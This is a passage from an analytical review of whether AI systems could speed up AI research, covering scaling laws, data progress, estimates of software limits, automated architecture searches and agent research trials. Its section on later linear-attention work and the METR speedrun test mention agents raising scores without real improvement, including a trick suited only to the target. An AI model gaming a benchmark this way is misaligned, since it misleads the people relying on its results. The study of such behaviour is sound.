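Earlier measurements had suggested that architecture doesn't affect the slope. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time in all. They trained each network on a series of subsets of the same dataset, each about twice the size of the one before. In every field, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Better architectures lowered the whole curve without changing its slope.

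This is consistent with the later finding, because Hestness and colleagues plotted error against data rather than compute. A design that learns the same amount from each sentence with fewer operations could have the same slope against data but a steeper one against compute. They also used older architectures, such as LSTM layers with an added attention layer for translation.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give theoretical reasons to expect most changes to leave b alone. They argue that the exponents follow from a few generic features of current models, including the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities and the way many layers average out each other's errors. Models that share these features belong to one "universality class" and have the same exponents, whatever their other details. Liu and Gore therefore expect near-term gains to come from coefficients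 such as a, though they think that studying the present class may reveal a way to a better one. Their account fits the experiments on transformers and LSTMs quite well, since changes within the transformer family hardly affected b, while moving from LSTMs to transformers did.

Another theory attributes the slope to the text itself. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of a text collection to predict how fast error falls with more data. One is how quickly the correlation between two words fades with distance, and the other is how much each extra word of context reduces uncertainty about the next word. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and its predictions closely matched the measured curves of two kinds of transformer on two text collections. If the text sets the slope whenever data is the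 limit, a new architecture has less to improve. But the theory covers only that case, and companies have usually been limited by compute as well.

Elsewhere the design clearly matters. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) surveys earlier work on networks that predict the forces between atoms. When researchers build the symmetries of physical space into such a network, so that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces, the exponents for data, compute and network size all change. The survey also covers artificial languages with a strict hierarchical structure. Convolutional networks, an older design that first combines neighbouring items, improve faster than transformers on these languages. So the transformer is not the best learner for every kind of data, and it is an open question whether human language also has structure that transformers fail to exploit.

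The most direct claim of a steeper curve for language comes from *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026), which studied networks that grow during training, for instance by passing each text through the same layers more and more times. It reports that this kind of growth raises the exponent, and that one such model with 7.4 billion weights matched a 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on a set of tests with roughly 20 times less compute. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so part of that factor may reflect better training text and other later improvements. The higher exponent is more relevant to premise 2 than the factor of 20, because it would mean that the gain increases with scale. If other groups confirm the result, researchers will have raised b with a fairly modest change to the transformer, and changes that raise b may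 be less rare than the record up to 2023 suggests.

### Better text as a rival explanation

All this work credits the network's design and training procedure with progress that may owe more to better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters label everything except compute "algorithmic" and so overlook improvements in data. His main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He describes their architectures and training methods as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes this to Qwen3's training text, which included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering material similar to the tasks in standard tests, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages.

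Millidge wrote from experience and admitted he had no detailed evidence. He proposed training old and new architectures on both old and new data, with equal compute, to see where the gains come from.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, trained networks on different combinations of published model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10^19 operations and scored the networks on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so new recipes did not need new text to work.

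These results are compatible with the transformer's large share of the gains, because the two studies cover different things. The oldest recipe Patel and Han tested was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change of architecture. They also scored networks on test questions, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured errors in predicting text from a fixed collection, where better training text has much less chance to improve the score. The transformer brought a very large gain, and most of the public progress in pretraining since then has come from better training text.

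This result is mixed for premise 2. At the scale of the experiment, six years of public work on the transformer recipe produced less than a fourfold gain. Perhaps designs similar to the transformer have little room left for improvement, or perhaps researchers would have found more by trying very different ones. Gains from better text are also limited, because most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same web crawl, and people can sort a fixed stock of text only so well. Text written by AI systems might extend the supply, but Patel and Han didn't test it.

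They also warn against reading their 3.7 as the full value of better models. Many changes to the architecture matter because they keep large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which lets companies use more compute. Small experiments don't measure this benefit. The balance could also shift at larger scales because a big network can absorb mediocre text that would waste a small one's capacity.

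### Recent innovations that are hard to classify

Three of the most important changes of recent years don't fit neatly into one kind of gain.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a transformer's layers with many parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and sends each word through only a few of them. The model can then store much more knowledge without doing much more arithmetic per word. Gundlach and colleagues counted this as a constant factor of two, which means a lower a. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites two other studies in which the gain grew with scale. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ by more than the multipliers suggest, because the larger gain is for the smaller training run, but in both studies the advantage behaves like a higher b. If the studies are right,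 the curve can get steeper without abandoning the current paradigm, since mixture-of-experts models are still recognisably transformers, and the period up to 2023 contained at least three scale-dependent improvements instead of two.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for writing out steps that end in a correct answer, lies outside the curve. Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run. Tillman thinks this method has probably produced the largest single leap of the last few years. Millidge also ranks it first among the real algorithmic improvements, but says it depended heavily on data. It is an example of a new abstraction that brought a large gain without a new architecture.

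The gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale as well, because a model has to succeed sometimes for there to be anything to reinforce. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the model makes 64 attempts at each problem, it will usually learn nothing from a given problem. If one in ten succeeds, it will have about six successes per problem to learn from. Tillman considers the evidence that the gains depend on scale suggestive but not conclusive, since nobody has measured how the value of reinforcement learning changes with compute. Even if someone had thought of the method much earlier, companies could hardly have made it work, because the models of the time would have failed too often.

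The third group of innovations changes attention. Ordinary attention compares each word with every earlier one, so a text of 1,000 words involves about 500,000 comparisons and a text of 100,000 words about five billion. Sparse attention compares each word with a selected few. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Several Chinese companies released such models in 2025. DeepSeek used sparse attention in an experimental version of its main model, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear used three layers of linear attention for every layer of ordinary attention.

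These designs save little on short texts but a great deal on long ones. They can make it practical for a model to work with whole books or large programs, which could lower E slightly and open up new tasks. They can also make a model worse, because a summary of fixed size has to leave things out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a similar trade-off in a 2019 variant of attention, which cut memory use enough to make long texts practical but made models somewhat worse. Later variants recovered most of the lost quality. Work on attention has so far mainly extended what companies can do with transformers, and has provided little evidence of a steeper curve.

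### How far software might be from its limits

We can't tell from past gains how much room remains. The most explicit estimate comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They estimate that the software of the first AI system able to replace every human researcher at an AI company could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. Each order of magnitude means that the same training compute produces a model as capable as one that would previously have needed ten times as much.

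The first part of the estimate compares the computation needed to train the AI system with the computation in a human lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden put the human figure at 10^24 operations, or about 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, and assume that training the system would take 10^28. On these numbers, the person learns with 10,000 times less computation, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to six orders of magnitude because both numbers are very uncertain.

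The second part asks how far human learning is from the best possible. They list seven sources of further gain and guess a factor for each:

| Source of gain beyond human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data for each connection in the network | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
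| Combining the traits that make some people abler than others | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Direct exchange of internal states between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these factors come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of that range to 10 because they thought 14 was too high and suspected some double counting. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first part gives a total of 6 to 16. The ablations of small transformers give some support for lowering the estimate, since the combined gain was only about two-thirds as large, on a logarithmic scale, as predicted from the separate gains. Shrinking 14 orders of magnitude by the same proportion gives about 9.

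Much of this room has little to do with architecture. The first three rows, which concern data, account for about half of the total at the low end and 60% at the high end. The rows on physical constraints, human variation and learning algorithms are the closest to what a new design could supply. Together they total 1.4 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, which would still be a factor of about 30 to 30,000.

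The largest row is also one of the most doubtful. It applies a rule from language models, about 20 words of training text for each weight, to the brain. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. The rule would call for two million times more data. But the rule describes how to train transformers with the least compute, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may well have a different optimum.

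They add that even the bottom of their range exceeds any gain on record, which is another reason for scepticism. The training efficiency for matching GPT-2 improved by two orders of magnitude in three years, and they know of no much larger gain over any period. The estimate is best read as an argument that software is unlikely to be close to its limits, since several of the guesses would have to be badly wrong for it to be that close. The difference between 6 and 16 rests mostly on judgement.

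Even with a lot of room left, progress might not accelerate for long. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the return to research, r, falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Their median values are an initial r of 1.2 and a distance to those limits of 11 orders of magnitude. With those values, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, when efficiency has risen by a factor of about 70. Progress would then continue for a long time, but more and more slowly. Starting with an r of 2.4 would keep progress accelerating for more than half the distance. Davidson and Houlden warn that r might fall much sooner or much later than this. They also leave out radical paradigm changes, which they think could make progress much faster than their model predicts, or much slower if the current paradigm stopped yielding results.

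### The brain as evidence for better designs

The comparison with human learning matters for premise 2 because the brain already exists. If a brain becomes an expert researcher with 10^24 operations, then some method of learning that efficiently is possible. An obvious objection is that evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a neural network starts with random weights. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which used such comparisons to forecast AI, estimated that all nervous systems over evolutionary history performed roughly 10^41 operations. If that is the fair comparison, human intelligence took far more computation to produce than any AI system.

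Evolution, however, could pass on only a small amount of information. Davidson and Houlden note that the human genome can specify at most about 10^9 bits of a learning algorithm. That is one bit for every 100,000 connections in the brain, far too little to store what an adult knows. The genome can set out the brain's general layout, its rules for learning, and some inborn reflexes and preferences. In AI terms, this resembles an architecture and a training method more than a set of trained weights. The objection therefore suggests that finding the brain's design took an enormous search, which is a problem for premise 3, but it doesn't refute the claim that a much more efficient design exists. AI researchers may search far more cleverly than evolution did, but we can't tell from the brain how much more cleverly.

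A second objection is that people learn from different data. A child sees, touches and moves things, tries out actions and gets corrections from adults who know what the child has misunderstood. A language model gets mostly text written for other purposes. If the difference in efficiency comes mainly from richer experience, a new architecture trained on the same text would not close the gap. Letting AI systems learn from interaction might close it, but that would count as a new source of training signal. Nobody has separated the two explanations by training a brain-like learner on text alone, so the four orders of magnitude can't all count as room for better architectures.

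Hardware complicates the comparison further. Evolution developed the brain's learning rules and physical structure together, so a method that works well in living tissue may work badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. Davidson and Houlden mention this as a disadvantage for AI, but they also point out that software can use the same weights in many parts of a network and update all of them at once, while a connection in the brain changes only in response to nearby activity.

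### The view that current methods are not enough

Some prominent researchers think new ideas are necessary as well as possible. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed systems that learn an internal model of the world from video and other sensory data, and predict abstract features of what will happen next instead of every detail. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He thought current models generalise much worse than people do, and that more compute alone would not fix this.

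In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might progress from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at the human level, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be more capable than large organisations of people. They report a fairly broad consensus that pretraining, fine-tuning and extra computation at the time of use are together not enough for AGI. They distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm, such as better memory or the ability to keep learning after release, from paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures or ways of adjusting weights. They think some evolutions will be necessary for AGI. They also think paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict and will probably come once researchers have exhausted the evolutions.

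*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes to superintelligence, which are a paradigm shift, further scaling, recursive self-improvement, and large groups of cooperating AI agents. Several could contribute at once. If millions of copies of a human-level system can outperform any human organisation, superintelligence might arrive without a much better architecture. It would then remain possible even if Premise 2 were false, although progress on fixed resources would still run into diminishing returns.

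The report also lists barriers, including a shortage of good data, rising costs, the lack of reliable tests for superhuman systems, and the possibility that today's kind of neural network can't reach AGI. Another barrier is that research gets harder, though Genewein and colleagues think this may be only a minor friction. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. But in their calculation, better algorithms provide only about a threefold gain each year, and the rest comes from buying more and better chips. With a fixed stock of chips, the same increase would take about two and a half years, if algorithms kept improving at that rate. The argument also covers only the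 thinking part of research, not the experiments.

The opinion that current methods won't be enough supports premise 2 less than it may seem to. A limit on transformers would create a need for better approaches, but it wouldn't guarantee that any exist or that anyone could build them. Such a limit has also been hard to locate. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026 that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. Companies rarely publish the architectures of their newest models, so outsiders can't tell how much refining the transformer contributed to these results and how much came from changes that would count as a new design.

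## What automated searches for architectures and algorithms have found

Premise 3 of the escape argument, that AI systems can find much better approaches, is easiest to check where a computer can score every attempt. AI researchers have run automated searches in such settings for about a decade, and language models have recently made these searches much more flexible. The searches have produced improvements, some of which Google has used in training its frontier models, but most of the improvements are small.

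### The search loop

A search program repeatedly changes some code, runs it, scores the result and keeps the change if the score improves. Older programs picked changes from a fixed list, but newer ones use a language model to write the changes, so they can try almost anything a programmer could write.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better programs. It keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. An evaluator, typically provided by the user, then scores the new versions. Keeping a population helps because a program with a slightly lower score sometimes leads to a better one later.

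The evaluator limits what a search can find. A search may need thousands of trials, so each evaluation has to use little compute. In AI research, the evaluator therefore often measures how well a small network learns in a short time. This favours changes that help small networks, and a search at a small enough scale would probably have selected the LSTM over the transformer.

### Neural architecture search

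In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others. Using 800 graphics processors, they trained 12,800 small image-recognition networks and found one about as good as the best human designs. Other researchers later found that picking designs at random from the same set of options did nearly as well as several more sophisticated search methods, so much of the credit belonged to the people who had chosen those options.

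David So, Chen Liang and Le applied the idea to the transformer in 2019. They had a program mutate the ordinary transformer and scored the variants on English-to-German translation. The Evolved Transformer matched a large ordinary transformer while using 38% fewer weights, but its advantage narrowed in the biggest models they tried. Google used it in 2020 for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, but went back to a fairly standard transformer for the much larger PaLM in 2022.

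Some small components found by neural architecture search lasted longer, and are used in large language models whose overall architecture people designed. In 2017, an automated search at Google over activation functions, the simple functions that a network applies to each number between layers, found Swish, which other researchers had already proposed under another name. PaLM and Meta's Llama models use Swish as part of a larger function that a human researcher designed. A search in 2021 found another activation function, the squared ReLU, which NVIDIA used in a model with 340 billion weights.

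### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve searches over computer programs in general. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system uses two Gemini models to change the programs, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to make better suggestions. The system's best-known result is a new way to multiply matrices.

The standard method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because a program can divide large matrices into four-by-four grids of blocks and use the same method again to multiply the blocks. For n-by-n matrices, the number of operations grows as n^2.7925 instead of n^2.8074.

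Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method had much practical value. The method used complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the count for real matrices was somewhere between 50 and 144 multiplications. He also noted that theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, although those are completely impractical.

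Researchers soon removed the first objection. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives an equivalent method that needs only fractions. But it required many extra additions, and the leading term in its operation count was 7n^2.7925 at best, against 5n^2.8074 for the best version of Strassen's method. By that measure, it would need fewer operations only once matrices had nearly seven billion rows. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice*, cut the coefficient from 7 to about 5.67, lowering the break-even point to about 4,500 rows. That comparison uses only the leading terms and leaves out the time a chip spends moving numbers in and out of memory.

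The lower exponent here describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size for large matrices. It is unrelated to b, the scaling exponent, because a network learns the same thing whichever method its chips use to multiply matrices. The method also improves on earlier ones within a scheme that Strassen invented, so it hardly counts as a new principle.

AlphaEvolve's most direct contribution to AI was speeding up a kernel, a short program that carries out one heavily used operation on a chip. It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made the kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The saving is a constant factor, and Google's use of it on Gemini shows that it holds at the largest scale. If better methods cut the cost of training threefold each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress.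 Google DeepMind also credits AlphaEvolve with a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power, and with speeding up an attention kernel by up to 32.5%.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. Davis notes that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of attempts where its predecessor needed millions, but that Google DeepMind did not publish how much computing power or human time the work took. The human time may have been considerable, since *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months refining the goals they gave the system.

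### ASI-Arch and the search for new attention designs

ASI-Arch comes closer to what escaping diminishing returns would require, because it searches for architectures. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which language models propose a design, train it, analyse the outcome and propose another. The search was limited to linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text. The system ran 1,773 experiments, which took about 20,000 hours of processor time according to the first version of the paper. It found 105 designs that Xu and colleagues call state of the art. Their baseline was DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention design. The best new design improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did, another existing design.

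Some of the 105 designs may not improve on the best that people had already built. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same numbers but describes the 105 as designs that beat DeltaNet. Mamba2, a human design, also beats DeltaNet in Xu and colleagues' comparison, so a design could be among the 105 without beating Mamba2.

The best score may also be partly luck, because two training runs of the same design give slightly different scores. If all 1,773 designs had been equally good, the best score would still have been more than three standard deviations above the average. Retesting the top designs reduces this problem, and the researchers selected five designs for larger tests. They also checked that no design could see the words it was supposed to predict, since a search that selects only for high scores would keep a design that did.

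The search also started from existing research. *ASI-Evolve* describes loading the system with about 150 notes from 100 papers on linear attention and related designs. The system explored a family of designs that people had already discovered, so even its best result is a refinement within it.

Xu and colleagues first called their paper "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under that title. AlphaGo was the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, partly with moves that experts had not expected. The comparison was overstated, because a gain in test scores could come from a lower a or a higher b, and only a series of increasingly large networks can separate the two. A similar moment for architecture would need a design whose advantage held across such a series and that other groups adopted.

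Later work takes more precautions. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compares designs trained with the same number of operations and tests several abilities, because agents can raise a score without making a model better overall. The paper warns that these safeguards can't guarantee that a design is new.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set an AI agent to work on nanochat, his code for training a small language model. The agent changed the code, trained a network for about five minutes on one chip, and kept the change if the prediction error fell. Fortune (2026) reported that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied them to a network with 24 layers instead of 12, and the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

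Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* lists some of the changes. One step in the attention calculation lacked an adjustable multiplier, which spread attention too thinly over the text. Another part of the network had no protection against overfitting, and several settings of the rule for adjusting weights were slightly off. Karpathy had tuned this code by hand and missed all of these problems. Each change repairs an existing design, and together they give an improvement by a constant factor of about 1.12. It is encouraging that the gain persisted when the network was made twice as deep, although both networks are tiny compared with a frontier model.

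Schmid reports in a later essay, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, that the company Prime Intellect ran the loop at a larger scale, with 10,000 trials, and beat the human baseline, though he doesn't say by how much. More trials can evidently take a search past what people have done on a small, well-defined task. He adds that all these systems rely on a score that the agent can't change. People therefore still decide what counts as better, and a search for a new paradigm may need a new measure of progress as well as new code.

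### Why agents may run out of improvements early

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why such searches make quick progress and then stall. They compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but slowly. An agent picks faster for the same money but can reach only the lower ones. In slightly different notation, the model is:

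share of apples left = s × e^(−pH − qG) + (1 − s) × e^(−pH)

H is spending on people and G is spending on agents. The share of apples within the agents' reach is s, and p and q are how fast people and agents find the apples they can reach. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose an agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as people do (p = 0.1 for people, q = 1 for the agent). With one unit of spending, the agent picks 25% of the tree and people pick about 10%. After five units, both have picked just under 40%. Doubling the spending to ten units would bring people to 63%, but the agent would pick only another 0.3% of the tree because it has almost run out of apples it can reach.

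A company that wanted the most for its money would switch back to people long before the two curves cross, after about 1.8 units in this example. By then the agent has picked a third of the tree, and the next dollar buys as much from a person as from the agent. People then continue at the same proportional rate as before. A stronger model raises s and brings another jump, followed by another stall. Cunningham and Shetty think real progress would look smoother, since companies release models often and also use them to help people.

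They extend the model so that the improvements one agent finds help the next agent find harder ones. Progress then continues without people only if enough of the remaining improvements are just slightly too hard for the current agent. They suspect that pretraining, where full-scale tests are slow and expensive, offers few easy improvements, and that agents may make more progress by working on prompts and the software around a model.

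Some of the improvements agents have found involved no new abstraction or architecture. In one set of optimisation tasks, an agent made a program 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard library. The successful changes in Karpathy's autoresearch project included a new random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights, and the gain from that change was probably luck. Karpathy said that the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

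The NanoGPT speedrun contest allows AI systems' ideas to be compared with people's. In April, METR (2026) classified 77 successive records by originality. The most important new idea was Muon, a human contributor's rule for adjusting weights. It cut training time by 21% and has since been used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. AI systems were credited in four records, all of which refined known techniques. The two for which Cunningham and Shetty give a figure saved about 1% each. But most recent human records were also modest improvements, and each of the four AI-credited records had a human co-contributor, so METR doesn't think those four show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's.

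The apple-picking model also assumes a fixed number of apples, while the escape argument relies on new paradigms, which would be more like new trees. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that one discovery can open up room for others and that they assume this away. Their model gives a good reason to expect agents to stall within a paradigm, but it doesn't cover whether they could start another one.

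### Measuring where agents stop

METR (July 2026) uses the point where the two curves cross as a measure called the "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value than people below that amount and worse value above it.

METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. It started the models from a record set in March 2026, gave them 32 chips to experiment with, and spent up to $10,000 on a run. It then reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times and found that the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best results were a speedup of about 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% from GPT-5.5, as much as one or two typical human contributions.

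The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of the first gain and 50% of the second. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text, which it found by studying how long each training step took. He rejected a trick that stops updating part of the network when its error is within 0.001 of the target, because it suits only that target. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, largely combinations of a few settings.

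The dollar horizons are less certain than the gains because they depend on an estimate that each 1% gain in speed takes $2,500 of human labour. That estimate comes from interviews with two contributors and from a language model's guesses. If the true cost were $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. If it were $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400.

In the same data, the human labour needed to cut the record by a further 1% changed surprisingly little as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones equation, this would mean a β of about zero, so people were not yet facing diminishing returns. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

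Several features of the test could make agents look worse than they are. The starting code already contained some improvements from AI systems, which may have included some of the easiest ones to find. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up used them inefficiently, and expects a better one to make the gains cheaper but not much larger. Nobody tested people working with agents, a combination that could do better than either alone. The agents are also improving. Newer models found real speedups, while the two oldest found nothing that survived.

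### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI systems were finding many important improvements, the best published results should be improving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for this acceleration in seven long-running series of optimisation results. The series include results for CIFAR-10, a contest to train a small image-recognition network; Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems with whole-number choices; and MIPLIB, a public library of such problems.

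| Series | Recent progress | Known contribution from AI |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT training time | Regular since September 2025 | Five records, a small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 training time | About 23% off the 2.59-second record | The newest accepted record |
| Stockfish playing strength | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One change that made the program 0.6% faster |
| Gurobi speed | 1.4-fold over four yearly releases | None announced |
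| MIPLIB best known solutions | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Hutter Prize for text compression | No new record since October 2023 | None claimed |
| Best proven exponent for matrix multiplication | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | None |

None of the seven shows a clear acceleration, but computer security appears to. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 between January and early August 2026. AI discovered at least 18 of those 39. Mathematics is in between, with some long-open problems solved but no reliable measure of the overall pace.

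METR calls the lack of acceleration in optimisation somewhat of a puzzle, given the many individual successes researchers have reported. It suggests that people may be spending far more on looking for vulnerabilities, or that language models may be better at finding them. The difference may also come from how the records work, since every new vulnerability counts, however minor, whereas a new speed record has to beat everything that people and machines have already found.

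Companies may also be keeping their best discoveries secret. Anthropic has deliberately limited how much its Fable 5 model helps with requests to develop frontier language models, which suggests the model has some use for that work. OpenAI has disclosed one internal result, in which GPT-5.6 Sol ran the training of a speculator, a small model that guesses the next words for a large one to check. This made producing text more than 15% more efficient. The gain is a useful constant factor, and the technique was already well known.

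As of October 2026, no company appears to have publicly confirmed that an automated search produced the overall architecture of a frontier model. Such a model could exist in secret. The machine-made improvements that companies have confirmed, such as AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini, make existing designs cheaper to train or run.

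## Whether AI systems can form new abstractions

Automated searches such as AlphaEvolve optimised a score, but research that leads to a new abstraction often starts without one because nobody knows yet what to measure. Premise 3 therefore depends partly on how well AI systems choose questions, recognise promising ideas and keep working on them when the first results are poor.

### Three marks of a new abstraction

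We can recognise a new abstraction by its novelty (it wasn't in the system's training data), reach (it makes several later problems easier) and adoption (others use it in their own work).

Attention has all three, if we count a human idea as novel when it was absent from the earlier literature. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2014 to improve machine translation. Earlier networks compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-size summary before translating it. With attention, the network could draw on each original word as it chose the next word of the translation. Researchers then used attention for image recognition and for predicting protein shapes, and the transformer depends on it.

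The faster kernel that AlphaEvolve found for Gemini is novel, and Google has adopted it, but it lacks reach. It does the same multiplication in less time and is of little use for other problems.

A new proof of an old conjecture isn't a new abstraction in this sense if its method works only for that conjecture. Some proofs have more reach. In 1947, Paul Erdős showed that the connections in a large network can be coloured without creating certain patterns. Instead of constructing such a colouring, he proved that a random one would avoid the patterns with a probability above zero, so at least one had to exist. Mathematicians have since used this "probabilistic method" on many unrelated problems.

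These marks are hard to check. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often can't confirm that a concept is new. Adoption also takes time: three years passed between the first use of attention in translation and the transformer. If an AI system had formed an important concept in the summer of 2026, we might not know it yet.

### Giving agents an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of open-ended AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables is receiving a different kind of data from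 what it expects.

For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled approaches the original authors had tried early on.

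The agents did worse once those hypotheses failed their first tests. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. David Africa, an author of the personas paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agent working on tables dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after trying them on small or artificial datasets. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

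This habit would be especially harmful in a search for new architectures, because a better design can look worse at first. Even the transformer may perform worse than the LSTM in very small training runs, so an agent with this habit could have rejected the transformer.

The agents also had plenty of warning. Separate AI reviewers read the drafts, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never restarted with a different approach. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

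Kirgis and colleagues group the problems into five failure modes: poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish, uncreative responses to design flaws, failure to abandon dead ends, a poor sense of time and money, and a tendency to forget instructions. The researchers disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief. Becoming locked into a belief might be easier to fix, since an agent that proposes good hypotheses but gives up on them too soon may mainly need better habits.

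Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. Some of the core team had publicly doubted that recursive self-improvement would soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed.

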